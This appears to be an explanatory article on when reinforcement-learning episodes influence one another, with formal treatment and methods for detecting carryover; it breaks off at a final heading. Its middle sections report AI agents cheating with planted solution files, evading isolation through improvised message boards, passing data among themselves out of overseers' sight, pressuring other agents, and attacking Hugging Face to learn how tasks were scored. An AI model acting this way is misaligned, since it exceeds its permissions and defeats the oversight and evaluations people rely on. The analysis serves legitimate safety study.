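# When one training episode can affect the next: the independence assumption in reinforcement learning

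## Episodes and the assumption that they are independent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that brought more reward. Engineers use it to train programs that play games, steer robots and hold conversations. Training usually consists of a series of separate attempts, called episodes, and most of the theory assumes that no episode affects any other. Many real training setups break that assumption. For instance, a news recommender that learns from clicks can change what its readers want to read, and so change how they respond in later episodes.

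Blackjack is a small example that has all the parts of a reinforcement learning problem. In the version in the textbook chapter *Monte Carlo Methods*, one player plays against the dealer. The player sees her own cards and one of the dealer's, and either asks for another card or stops. Whoever ends closer to 21 without going over wins. Each game is one episode. The state is the situation in which the player must choose: her total, the dealer's visible card, and whether she holds an ace that she can count as 11. There are 200 states in all. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "ask for a card unless the total is 20 or 21". Today the policy is usually a neural network with parameters θ.

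The return is the total reward within one episode, here +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In longer tasks, designers often discount rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. When a game ends, the dealer deals a new one, which is the reset. The probabilities of the possible opening hands form the start-state distribution, written ρ.

The chapter assumes an infinite deck, so the cards already dealt don't affect the cards to come. If the dealer instead used a single deck without reshuffling, every card the player asked for in one game would be missing from the next.

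### The assumption in formal terms

A trajectory τ is the full record of an episode: the start state s₀, the first action a₀, the next state s₁, and so on to the end. For a policy π_θ, and leaving the rewards aside, the probability of a trajectory is

p_θ(τ) = ρ(s₀) · π_θ(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π_θ(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

where P gives the chance of each next state after a given state and action. The independence assumption is that, for fixed θ, the trajectories τ₁, τ₂, …, τₙ are independent draws from this one distribution. The parameters θ enter only through the policy's own choices. Neither ρ nor P changes with what happened in earlier episodes, or in episodes running in parallel.

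Authors tend to state this assumption in passing. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, states it in half a sentence: "one episode does not affect the environment dynamics of the next". *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, 2020) is more exact. It distinguishes the task, which ends after finitely many steps, from the learning environment, which is an endless loop of such tasks. Its "homogeneity condition" requires the probabilities of what comes next to be the same for every state that ends an episode and every action the agent takes there. In a card game, for example, the probabilities for the next deal would be the same whether the player had just won or gone bust. In symbols, P(s, a) = P(s′, a′) for all such states s and s′ and all actions a and a′.

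The main thing this buys is the right to average. Let J(θ) be the expected return of the policy, R₁, …, Rₙ the returns of n episodes, and σ² the variance of a single return. The average of the returns has expected value J(θ), and its variance is

σ²/n + (2/n²) × the sum of Cov(Rᵢ, Rⱼ) over all pairs i < j.

If episodes are independent, every covariance is zero and the variance of the average return is σ²/n, so the average's typical error is σ/√n. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues from the law of large numbers that, when estimating values, the sample mean converges to the true value because each return is an independent draw. Blackjack returns lie between −1 and +1, so σ is at most 1, and 10,000 games are enough to estimate the expected return to within about 0.01. Cutting that error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many games.

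Even weak dependence can make the error much larger than the formula σ/√n gives. Suppose σ is 1 and every pair of returns has a correlation of 0.01. After 10,000 games, the error is about 0.1, ten times what the formula gives, and more games will never bring it below 0.1.

Huang also shows that if the homogeneity condition holds and every policy finishes its episodes in finite average time, the endless stream of states has a single steady-state distribution under each policy. This helps justify algorithms that update from a few steps at a time instead of waiting for whole episodes.

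### Other kinds of dependence

Data in reinforcement learning is full of dependence, and most of it has nothing to do with one episode reaching another.

Steps within an episode are correlated. A card player's total after a new card depends on her total before it, and two consecutive frames of a video game are nearly identical. Neural networks train badly on long runs of near-duplicates, which is the usual reason for experience replay, where the algorithm stores past steps in a buffer and trains on a random selection from it. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, discusses replay under the heading of "the approximate IID assumption", where IID means independent and identically distributed. The assumption that episodes are independent is different because it treats each whole trajectory as a single sample, so it allows any amount of correlation within an episode. Replay also doesn't help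 when episodes affect each other. Shuffling the buffer changes the order in which the network trains on the steps, but by then the environment has already reacted to the policy.

The world can also change for reasons unrelated to the system's actions. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a crash-prediction system that learns from summer data and then encounters snowy roads. The paper reserves the term auto-induced distributional shift for changes that an algorithm's own behaviour causes, so the snow does not count. Snow still breaks the formal assumption, since winter episodes come from a different distribution than summer ones, and a week of bad weather will make that week's returns correlated. An evaluator has to allow for this when computing error bars, but the policy cannot exploit it, because its actions do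 not affect the weather.

The third case causes the most confusion, because the policy does bring it about. Training changes θ, the new policy behaves differently, and so later episodes look different from earlier ones. *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025) formally separates this from any change in the environment. It defines the learning algorithm as a map from all the data of the first k−1 episodes to the policy for episode k. Past episodes therefore influence later ones by design, but every episode still begins from the same distribution μ and follows the same transition probabilities. *Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration itself is Joint Differentially Private* (2026) has the same structure with one fixed initial state. This is why the independence assumption is stated "for fixed θ". One way to check whether it holds is to imagine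 switching the updates off, which removes any connection that runs only through θ. If what the policy does in one episode still alters the start state, the dynamics or the reward of another, the episodes are linked.

### Where an episode ends

So far an episode has been whatever the designer defines as one. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on risks from advanced AI, argues in his report *Scheming AIs* that the word covers two things. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit of time, such as a game of chess or one conversation between a chatbot and a user, at the end of which the designers give reward. The incentivized episode is the stretch of time after an action over which training actively punishes the model for failing to optimise. Its length depends on which consequences of the action can affect the updates to the model's parameters. If training runs from January 1 to July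 1, the incentivized episode can be at most six months long, since no update responds to anything after July 1, and it may be much shorter.

The two senses often coincide, because designers tend to draw the boundary where the environment resets. But calling something an episode does not make it one in the second sense. Carlsmith imagines an agent that each day can either take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's agent, with the designers calling each day an episode. If the training method pushes the agent towards giving, as some methods might, the incentivized episode is longer than a day. Language models are a less artificial example. As Carlsmith understands the standard architecture, training rewards a model for internal computation that helps it predict later tokens (words or pieces of words) as well as the next one. Training can therefore favour looking further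 ahead even if someone calls the prediction of a single token an episode.

Training only creates pressure towards results within the incentivized episode, but the model can still acquire goals that extend beyond it. In another of Carlsmith's examples, designers train a model to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes, and the model acquires the goal of collecting gold coins over all time. Pursuing either goal can earn the same reward within the ten minutes, so the updates don't necessarily favour the shorter-term one.

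Carlsmith admits that the concept is imprecise. He counts only consequences that actually happen and then affect an update. By stipulation, he leaves out the case of a supervisor who rewards an action today because she expects it to have good results next year, although this also makes training sensitive to next year, in a way. One commenter on the Alignment Forum, where he posted this part of the report, called the concept confused and said that some of his conclusions about how likely such longer-term goals are do not follow. That dispute bears mainly on forecasts about what goals models will develop. Someone judging a training run doesn't need a perfectly sharp definition, but does need to know which consequences of an action can affect the updates. Carlsmith recommends looking closely at the details of the training process and running experiments.

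### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

When episodes are linked, a learner could exploit the link to improve its performance, but it may not do so. Krueger and colleagues define terms for these possibilities. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would increase performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training experience, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it performs the behaviour.

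If some users' clicks are harder to predict than others', a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks has an incentive to drive those users away, because losing them would raise its score. That incentive stays hidden when the learning algorithm never accounts for how recommendations affect who comes back. If the designers train twenty recommenders side by side and keep copying the best performers, this outer selection does respond to that effect, and it can reveal the incentive even though the performance measure hasn't changed. The recommenders may still never pursue the incentive, because working out which articles will repel which users could be too hard, or improving the predictions could raise the score more.

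For this reason, good behaviour is weak evidence that an incentive is hidden. The learner may have been too small, trained too briefly, or unlucky. Krueger and colleagues also note that hiding an incentive differs from forbidding the behaviour, since the recommender may still drive users away by accident.

In Carlsmith's terms, a problem arises when there is an incentive to influence later episodes and the incentivized episode is long enough to reveal it.

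### The cooperation test

Krueger and colleagues wanted to find out which algorithms reveal such incentives, so they looked for a problem easy enough that any learner would pursue the incentive if it was revealed. They adapted the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In their version, a single agent plays against its own past. Each round it chooses to defect or cooperate, and the state is the action it took in the previous round. A fair coin toss sets the state for the first round. The policy cannot see the state and consists of one number, which sets the probability of defecting. The rewards are as follows.

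| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, defecting brings 1/2 more than cooperating, and in either column, having cooperated in the last round brings 1 more than having defected. So defecting always gains 1/2 now and lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that weighs the next round by a discount factor γ should cooperate if γ is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so every round is an episode of one step and the learner is meant to be myopic, that is, to optimise only the current episode. A learner passes if it defects and fails if it mostly cooperates. In their experiments, learners trained with plain policy gradients, which adjust θ directly towards actions that earned more, passed, while learners trained with some other algorithms often failed.

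A parameter β, which Krueger and colleagues set to −1/2 in the main version, controls how much immediate reward a learner gives up by cooperating. At β = 0, cooperating does not reduce immediate reward, and above 0 it increases both immediate and later reward. Those settings serve as baselines, since a learner may cooperate there for entirely short-sighted reasons.

With rounds as episodes, the test breaks the independence assumption as directly as possible. The start state of each round is the last action of the round before, which is exactly the dependence that Huang's homogeneity condition rules out. Let p be the probability that the policy cooperates, and q the probability that a round begins in the good state, after cooperation. The expected reward in that round is

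q − p/2 − 1/2.

Under the independence assumption, q is a constant of the environment, and the best choice is to always defect (p = 0). But if the same policy plays round after round, q becomes equal to p. The average reward per round is then (p − 1)/2, which is highest at p = 1.

Averaging over episodes now measures something different from what it appears to measure. When policies are scored on single rounds that each begin with a fair coin toss, one that always defects earns 0 on average and one that always cooperates earns −1/2. Over a long unbroken run, the policy that always defects averages −1/2 and the one that always cooperates averages 0. Both evaluations are correct, but they rank the policies in opposite orders.

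### Two aims

A training run on linked episodes can therefore have either of two aims. The first is high long-run reward, which means maximizing the average return per episode, including the policy's effect on starting conditions. The second is confinement, which means giving the policy no reason to act for the sake of later episodes. If episodes are independent, these aims cannot conflict, because no action affects a later episode and the best policy for one episode is the best for all.

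Where the independence assumption fails, the aims of confinement and high long-run reward can conflict completely. In the cooperation test, a learner that always defects meets the aim of confinement but earns the lowest long-run average of any fixed policy. A learner that settles on cooperating earns the highest, which is evidence that confinement has failed. The purpose of the run determines which result counts as the fault. The designer of a warehouse robot would presumably want it to leave the shelves in good order for the next shift. Krueger and colleagues, with news recommenders in mind, do not want a system that makes its readers more predictable.

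## How one episode can affect another

Anyone who sets up or judges a training run first has to find out whether its episodes are linked. Episodes can be linked through anything around the learning algorithm, such as a robot's workbench, a file server or the people who rate the answers, so reading the algorithm is not enough. Reviewing the setup on paper can reveal many of these links before the run starts.

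### Inspecting a training setup

The inspection starts with a list of everything that still exists after an episode ends and everything shared by episodes that run at the same time. For a robot, this includes the objects on the table and the wear on the gripper. For a language model that writes and runs code, it includes network services, accounts on outside websites, caches of downloaded packages and the disk of the container (the closed-off software environment where the model's commands run). The list also includes the grader, the stored training data, the program that picks the next task, and the people who use or rate the system.

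An item links episodes only if the policy's actions can change it and it can affect another episode, either because that episode reads it or because it helps determine that episode's score. A log that agents write to but that no agent, grader or training process ever reads doesn't link episodes. Neither does the weather, because no robot can change it.

In symbols, let m be the condition of one item on the list. The other parts of the setup may depend on it:

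s₀ ~ ρ(· | m),  sₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ, m),  rₜ = r(sₜ, aₜ, m),  m′ ~ U(· | m, τ)

The sign ~ means the left side is a random draw from the distribution on the right. U gives the item's new condition m′ after an episode with trajectory τ. If U does not depend on the actions in τ, the policy cannot write to the item. If none of ρ, P and r depends on m, no other episode can read the item or be scored using it.

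The formula also sorts links by whether they change the start state, the dynamics or the reward, which shows whether the reset, the environment or the grader needs fixing. The sorting is partly a matter of convention, because a designer can always count m as part of the state, and every link then runs through the start state, as in the cooperation test.

One episode can affect another if permissions, networks and physics allow it, even if the designer didn't intend it. The effect can also be indirect. For example, a file written during one episode can affect later episodes if someone uses it to train the grader, even if no agent ever opens it.

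When episodes run one after another, an action that helps a later episode cannot raise the return of the episode in which it was taken. But when they run in parallel, an agent that helps another may get help back before its own episode ends. So even a perfectly myopic agent, which optimizes only its own episode's return, can have a reason to influence a parallel episode.

| Route | Example | What changes in the other episode | Which episodes it links |
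|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reset of a robot | Parts lie where the robot last dropped them | Start state; dynamics if the hardware wears | Successive |
| Reused container | A coding agent finds software that an earlier task installed | Start state; dynamics if old settings alter how commands run | Successive |
| Memory carried between tasks | An agent reads its notes on the last game | Start state | Successive; parallel if several copies share the notes |
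| Users who change | A reader's tastes shift after weeks of recommendations | Start state and reward | Mostly successive |
| Raters who change | A rater gets used to confident answers and marks down hesitant ones | Reward | Successive; parallel if one rater judges several runs |
| Reward model or data built from earlier outputs | Designers retrain the grader on the policy's last batch of answers | Reward; start state if the data supplies new tasks | Successive batches |
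| Other agents that learn | A rival pricing program adapts to yesterday's prices | Dynamics | Successive; parallel if the rival learns during play |
| Shared cache, file or service | Agents leave notes on a server that all of them use | Start state and dynamics | Both |

### What a reset leaves behind

Suppose a robot arm sorts parts from a tray. Between episodes, a script returns the arm to its home position but leaves the parts where they are. Handling the parts gently earns 10 points from a tidy tray and 6 from a scattered one, and leaves the tray tidy. Rough handling is faster and earns 1 point more in either case, but scatters the parts for the next episode. The carryover from one rough episode is therefore −4, because the next episode earns 4 points less than it would from a tidy tray. A robot that is always rough settles at 7 points per episode, compared with 10 for one that is always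 gentle.

An evaluator who tidies the tray by hand before every test would never see this effect. The rough policy would score 11 and the gentle one 10. Those scores are accurate for tidy trays, but a robot using the rough policy rarely encounters a tidy tray during training.

One episode can also affect the next when both run in the same software container. A coding agent might install a library to get one task working, and a program in the next task that should have failed without that library will then run. Starting every task from a fresh copy of the disk prevents this, but it does not reset anything outside the disk, such as a database on another machine or a daily limit on requests to a website.

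Physical wear is harder to undo, since no script can restore a worn gripper. Wear changes the dynamics because the same command now produces a weaker grip. If all policies wear the gripper equally, this drift doesn't depend on the policy, just as changes in the weather don't. But if rough handling wears the gripper faster, the policy's actions gradually affect every later episode.

### Memory carried between tasks

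Some links between episodes are deliberate. A designer may give an agent a notes file that persists from task to task, so that it doesn't have to relearn how a codebase works each time. What the agent writes during one task becomes part of the start state of the next. The designer wants this if the aim is high long-run reward, but the file also carries forward whatever else the agent has learned, including ways to cheat.

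Researchers tested this in 2026 by having language models play sequences of ten games with persistent memory. They planted flaws in the games, such as a file containing the solution to a puzzle, so that a program could detect with certainty when a model exploited one. Once a model had exploited a flaw, it almost always did so again. The researchers treat this repetition as a sign that the models were exploiting the flaws deliberately. In one case, while playing the word-guessing game Wordle, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had used a decrypted file in the previous game and was checking whether the same approach would work in the new one.

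In the Gemini case, information from one game affected the model's conduct in the next. The high rate of repeated cheating is weaker evidence of a link, because a model inclined to cheat would do so repeatedly even if it remembered nothing. To distinguish carryover from a general inclination to cheat, a designer can run the same games with the files erased and compare the results. The same kind of test can be used on any suspected route for carryover.

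Reusing an old trick also doesn't show that a model acts for the sake of later games, since the trick earns reward in the game where the model uses it. A model that gave up points now to leave useful notes would be better evidence. In the standard version of these games, reading and writing files does not use up a turn, so a model can leave a note without giving up any reward. In the cooperation test, by contrast, the learner loses half a point every time it improves the next round.

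### Users and raters who change

People are also part of the environment, and resetting it between episodes doesn't reset them. A chatbot might teach a user to phrase requests more clearly, which changes the start state of later conversations. It might also accustom the user to praise, which changes the reward because the user then rates an honest answer lower than a new user would. News recommenders raise the same problem on a large scale, and Krueger and colleagues simulated one to see which training methods exploit it.

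With paid raters, one episode can affect another only through the reward. A rater who has just read fifty confident answers may give a hesitant one a lower score than they would have on the first day, even though the question and answer are the same. Spreading the work over many raters makes this effect harder to notice but doesn't remove it. Suppose answers are assigned at random to 100 raters, and one answer permanently shifts its rater's scores by δ points. Each later answer has a 1 in 100 chance of going to that rater, so its expected score shifts by only δ/100. Over the next 10,000 answers, however, the expected shifts add up to 100δ.

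### Graders, data and opponents that learn

Designers often replace most human ratings with a reward model, a neural network trained to predict how people would rate an answer. If they later retrain it on ratings of the policy's recent answers, those answers affect how it scores the next batch. For example, if the policy stops producing a certain type of answer, the reward model gets no new ratings of that type, and its scores for such answers may become unreliable.

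This link differs from the ordinary one that training creates between episodes through θ. If the policy's parameters were frozen while the designers kept retraining the reward model, different frozen policies would still produce different answers and so lead to different reward models. The link therefore doesn't depend on the policy's updates. It works between batches rather than between neighbouring episodes, and the delay could be weeks.

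One model's episodes can also influence a successor trained on its stored outputs. A program that chooses tasks based on recent results links episodes more immediately. If it assigns easier tasks after a run of failures, failing now leads to a more favorable distribution of start states later.

Another learning agent has a similar effect. For example, two shops might use pricing programs that learn from each day's sales, with each day as an episode. If one program undercuts the other on Monday, the other may learn to match its price by Wednesday. The dynamics have then changed for the first program, because the same low price no longer attracts as many customers. An evaluator who stops the rival from learning to get a stable test removes this link between episodes from the test, but the link remains in training.

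### Notes on a shared service during training

A shared service can link episodes even if no agent leaves a message on it. On July 4, 2026, heavy activity by OpenAI's agents brought down a service that supplied software packages, according to OpenAI's technical report on that summer's events. Such an outage changes the dynamics for every other run that needs the service, because commands that worked earlier now fail.

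By then agents had been leaving each other messages on the same service for weeks. OpenAI gave each run its own container, but the containers fetched their packages from one internal server. On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and it left a note on the server asking for a copy. The next day other agents found notes of this kind, and over time they built up an improvised message board. They could do this without a security flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same credentials for the service. By the two questions of the inspection, the server linked episodes from the start, because agents could write to it and agents in other episodes could read what they wrote.

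Accounts differ on where the earliest activity took place. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), which covers a conference talk by OpenAI researchers, places it in a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's later report places it in a training run in which the agent had to complete a spreadsheet from files it could not open. The report is the better guide because it is more detailed and is OpenAI's own considered account. If it is right, the notes began during training, when rewards could change the model's parameters.

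OpenAI also found that training had reinforced such behaviour. In the reasoning text from past runs, it found rare cases in which agents collaborated through improvised channels, although OpenAI had not enabled its official collaboration tool. Often an agent had first left notes for its own later use, or to test a system, and another agent found them and inferred that other agents were present. In one of the training runs behind the model that was most active in July, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the behaviour began as a generalisation from training with the official tool, where collaboration is rewarded.

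These findings do not establish that training rewarded agents for helping other episodes. An agent can raise the return in its own episode by using a missing answer it finds in someone else's note, or by posting a request that gets a reply in time. Offering an answer in exchange for another may also raise that return. A myopic policy could therefore learn all three behaviors. It is clearer that an agent's behavior is not confined to benefiting its own episode when it gives something up and can expect nothing back before that episode ends.

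### The July 2026 incident

After the outage, OpenAI restricted the package service and removed the shared credentials. It resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and the next day agents set up a new message board on the service by a different method. Agents could still leave traces on the service that other agents could read, so removing the old board had not removed the link. Removing it also had not changed the agents' parameters. According to OpenAI, it had trained these agents while the earlier board existed, and the improvised collaboration in training probably made them more likely to think of a message board.

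Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what followed on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find clues about how the exercises were scored.

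These were evaluation runs, in which OpenAI was measuring the models' abilities. They therefore show episodes influencing each other under policies already shaped by training. The investigators did not examine the earlier incidents in training, so the evidence for those comes from OpenAI itself.

Many of the agents on the board had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises (22 percent), and that these exercises made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. Broken tasks therefore deserve special attention from a designer looking for links between episodes, because they give an agent both a reason and the time to try everything within reach.

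Some agents risked failing their own tasks to inform others, which was the most telling behaviour for the question of confinement. Some volunteered for experiments that would almost certainly leave them unable to finish if the experiments went wrong. Other agents tried to recruit participants who had little of their working budget left, sometimes putting considerable pressure on them. Wijk and colleagues found several cases in which an agent crashed or ended its own run while supplying the group with useful information.

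The agents often sacrificed less than it might seem. One recruiter argued that its target had no score left to lose because it had already seen a shortcut answer, which the agents wrongly believed would disqualify them. An agent that expects to score nothing gives up very little by helping, but it also has little to gain for its own episode, so self-interest is a poor explanation. The agents' reasoning suggested a general inclination to help their peers and a belief that the group's research would be widely useful.

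The messages had a large effect on other agents. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. An evaluator who treated those runs as 533 independent measurements of how often a model attacks an outside company would be badly misled, because most of the agents were responding to the same messages.

The investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises. They used AI agents for much of the reading, though they describe these as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators say they know of no important redactions beyond those they mark. The main counts come from a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts. The findings on how agents divided their effort are less certain because they depend on automated sorting of their messages.

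### Services outside the designer's control

One episode can affect another in the same way through a website that the designer does not own. Von Arx, Slade Byrd, Kitts and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, describe about 18,000 posts by AI agents that were looking up information on the web and sharing answers. They believe that this was a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, identifies the site as a largely dormant German programming wiki and reports that the agents used it for about two months. OpenAI confirmed the incident and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the system had failed to follow human intentions.

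Nolan describes the agents' work as evaluation tasks, so this case, too, is evidence about shared infrastructure, not direct evidence of what training rewarded. But it shows that an inspection for shared state has to look beyond the developer's own systems. Even if OpenAI had given every agent a fresh container and wiped every server it owned, the next agent could still have read the posts. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent pointed the others to a backup page.

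## Measuring whether episodes affect each other

Inspecting a training setup reveals how one episode could affect another, but not how much such effects change returns. Training logs contain thousands of successive episodes, but they aren't a reliable way to measure this, because an analysis of them can find a connection that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

### Why training logs mislead

The returns of successive episodes tend to be correlated during training because the policy improves and outside conditions drift. For example, a website that the agents use may be slow all afternoon. Correlation from either cause does not mean that the policy's actions in one episode affected the next.

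In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) describe this problem in a search engine. In their simplified example, a program predicts that a page is news, the engine features the page, more people click on it, and the extra clicks lead the program to rate the page as even more newsworthy. They point out that today's predictions are almost always strongly correlated with tomorrow's, but that this doesn't show that one causes the other.

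A log can also fail to show a real effect of one episode on the next. The part-sorting robot that is always rough earns 7 points in every episode, so its log shows no correlation, although each rough episode lowers the next one's return by 4 points. In the cooperation test, the correlation can even have the opposite sign from the effect. Suppose a fixed policy tosses a fair coin each round to decide whether to cooperate. Cooperating lowers the current return by 1/2 and raises the next by 1, so low returns tend to come just before high ones. The correlation between successive returns is −0.4, which doesn't show that cooperating helps the next round.

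### A randomised carryover test

An experiment avoids these problems by letting chance decide what happens in the earlier episode. The tester first freezes the policy to be measured, π, so that its parameters cannot change. She then picks two behaviours to compare, A and B, such as rough and gentle handling. Each trial has two episodes. A coin toss decides whether A or B acts in the first, the ordinary reset runs, and π acts in the second. The estimated carryover is

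D = (average return of π after A) − (average return of π after B).

The comparison uses only the second episode's return. Slow websites and other drift affect both arms equally on average, because the coin toss is independent of them. Freezing π removes the ordinary influence of one episode on the next through θ. Everything else must run as in training, including the reset script, the shared services and any rival that learns.

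On a live system, swapping in a different policy may be too disruptive. Wager and colleagues instead add a small random number to each published prediction, then check whether the next predictions depend on it. Since the noise is independent of everything else, any such dependence must come from feedback. A tester could likewise perturb a robot's grip force at random in one episode and regress the next episode's return on the perturbation. The variance of the estimated slope is roughly the variance of that return divided by n·σ_ν², where n is the number of trials and σ_ν² is the variance of the noise. Doubling the size of the perturbations therefore cuts the required number of trials to a quarter. But more noise also makes the live predictions worse, as *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) notes. Small perturbations also reveal only the effects of small departures from normal behaviour,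 so varying the grip force slightly would not show what happens when an agent leaves a note on a server.

### How many episodes the test needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of the measured return and δ the carryover that the tester wants to be able to detect. The number of trials per arm is approximately

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ².

For a two-sided 5% test, which raises a false alarm in 5% of experiments when there is no carryover, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, which means detecting a carryover of size δ in 80% of experiments, z₂ is 0.84. If σ is 1 and δ is 0.1, n is about 1,570. The two arms together need 3,140 measured episodes, and each of these needs an earlier episode, so the experiment takes 6,280 episodes in all. Detecting a carryover half as large takes four times as many episodes.

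In the cooperation test, the carryover is exactly 1, according to the reward table of Krueger and colleagues. With a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives 16 trials per arm. But one trial per arm is enough for a frozen policy that always defects, because it always earns exactly 1/2 after cooperation and −1/2 after defection.

Real returns are noisier, but the tester can often predict part of the noise. For instance, some tasks are harder than others, so she can subtract each task's average score before comparing the arms. If such predictions account for 75% of the variance, she needs about 390 trials per arm instead of 1,570. The predictions must use only information that the first episode could not have changed, or subtracting them may also remove the carryover.

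The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, which is a problem in a test for dependence. A randomisation test doesn't need this assumption. The tester keeps the recorded returns, redraws the coin tosses many times on a computer, and recalculates D for each simulated set of tosses. If the earlier behaviour makes no difference to any return, the real D should look like one of the recalculated values. The p-value is the share of all these values, including the real D, that are at least as extreme as the real D. This controls the rate of false alarms even if the environment drifts or a few returns are extreme.

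Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, point out that having few random assignments limits how small a randomization test's p-value can be. For example, four fair coin tosses have 16 possible outcomes, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/16, or about 0.06. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs at least five tosses, and a two-sided test may need more.

### How far back to look

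Varying one earlier episode reveals only effects that appear quickly. A thousand rough episodes might wear down a gripper that one would barely affect. To detect slower effects, the tester can let A or B act in k successive episodes before measuring π, but each trial then takes k + 1 episodes. With k = 20, the example above needs about 66,000 episodes instead of 6,280.

To test whether episodes affect each other through a reward model that is retrained on the policy's outputs, developers must include a whole batch of outputs and a retraining in each trial. Few could afford thousands of such trials. With ten retrainings per arm, the test reliably detects only effects that are at least about 1.3 times the standard deviation of the average return after a retraining.

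Researchers in other fields have long used switchback experiments, in which they switch a whole system back and forth between two treatments, often by tossing a coin for each block of time. In early versions, researchers alternated the diets of dairy cows to measure the effect on milk yield. Ride-hailing companies use switchback experiments to test prices across a whole city, because giving different prices to different drivers would let one group affect the other. The design's weakness is carryover, in which the previous treatment still affects the system after the switch.

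The part-sorting robot shows how badly this can distort a comparison. Suppose a coin toss before each episode decides whether the robot is rough or gentle. Half of all episodes then begin with a tidy tray, so rough episodes average 9 points and gentle ones 8. Rough handling looks better by 1 point, yet a robot that is always rough earns 3 points less than one that is always gentle. Keeping the same treatment for longer blocks of episodes and ignoring the first episode of each block gives the right answer, because the tray then reflects the current treatment.

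Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, analyse this remedy, known as a burn-in period, for systems in which past effects fade exponentially. Without burn-in, longer blocks reduce the bias from carryover but leave fewer blocks to average over. Even with the best block length, the error shrinks only as T^(−1/3), where T is the length of the experiment. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes a thousand times as much data, compared with a hundred times if there were no carryover. With suitable burn-in periods, the error shrinks almost as fast as it would without carryover. The assumption that effects fade exponentially may not hold for a worn gripper or a permanent note, whose effects can accumulate or persist.

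It is safer to make the burn-in slightly too long than too short. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, assume that effects last for at most m periods. Under their assumptions, the best design is to toss a fair coin about once every m periods. They also simulated what happens if the experimenter gets m wrong. In one simulation, the effect lasted for two periods and the true difference between the treatments was 3. The estimate averaged 3 when the experimenter assumed a duration of two or three periods, although assuming three increased the variance by half. When the experimenter assumed one period, the estimate averaged 2.

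Liu and Zhong offer a way to check a guess about how long carryover lasts. For a proposed duration m, they discard the first m periods after a randomised block and test whether later outcomes still depend on the treatment in that block. They start with the shortest duration and stop at the first one that the test fails to reject. They conclude that every rejected duration is too short, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting any of them. The duration at which they stop is not an estimate of how long carryover lasts, because the test may have had too little data to reject it. In their simulations, the test was also less likely to detect effects that appeared only after a delay.

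The relevant sample size for these tests is the number of random assignments, which can be far smaller than the number of observations. Liu and Zhong give the example of 20,000 ride requests in 20 blocks, which provide only 20 independent assignments. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) warns that switchbacks may be unsuitable where carryover is large, switching is costly or the system changes rapidly. If the tester can make fresh copies of the environment, separate trials are usually better.

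### Keeping the arms apart and testing parallel episodes

Suppose behaviour A leaves a useful note on a server that both arms share. Every later episode can read the note, whichever behaviour came just before, so returns rise in both arms and D stays near zero. The largest and most lasting effects can therefore be the easiest to miss. To avoid missing them, the tester needs to give each trial its own copy of everything the policy can change, with every copy starting in the same state. Where copying is impossible, as with outside websites, the tester can at least compare the first few trials with later ones.

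Agents should also have no access to the schedule of coin tosses. Liu and Zhong's carryover test assumes that future assignments do not affect current outcomes. For Bojinov and colleagues, the design guarantees this because passengers do not know the next hour's price. But an agent that can read files might find the schedule if the tester stores it on a shared disk.

When episodes run in parallel, none comes first, so the tester can instead run them in batches, each with its own copy of the shared services. In each batch, π acts in some episodes, and a single coin toss decides whether A or B acts in all the others. She compares π's returns between the two kinds of batch. Because episodes in the same batch are not independent measurements, the test needs more of them than the formula gives. If each batch contains 100 measured episodes whose returns have a correlation of 0.01, it needs about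 twice as many, or roughly 31 batches per arm.

The tester can combine the two designs by running several copies of the environment and switching each copy according to its own random schedule. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) develops such a design for online shops, assigning treatments at random across both items and time. The design belongs to a wider class of experiments that can detect effects spreading from one unit to another.

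### Estimating the effect from past data

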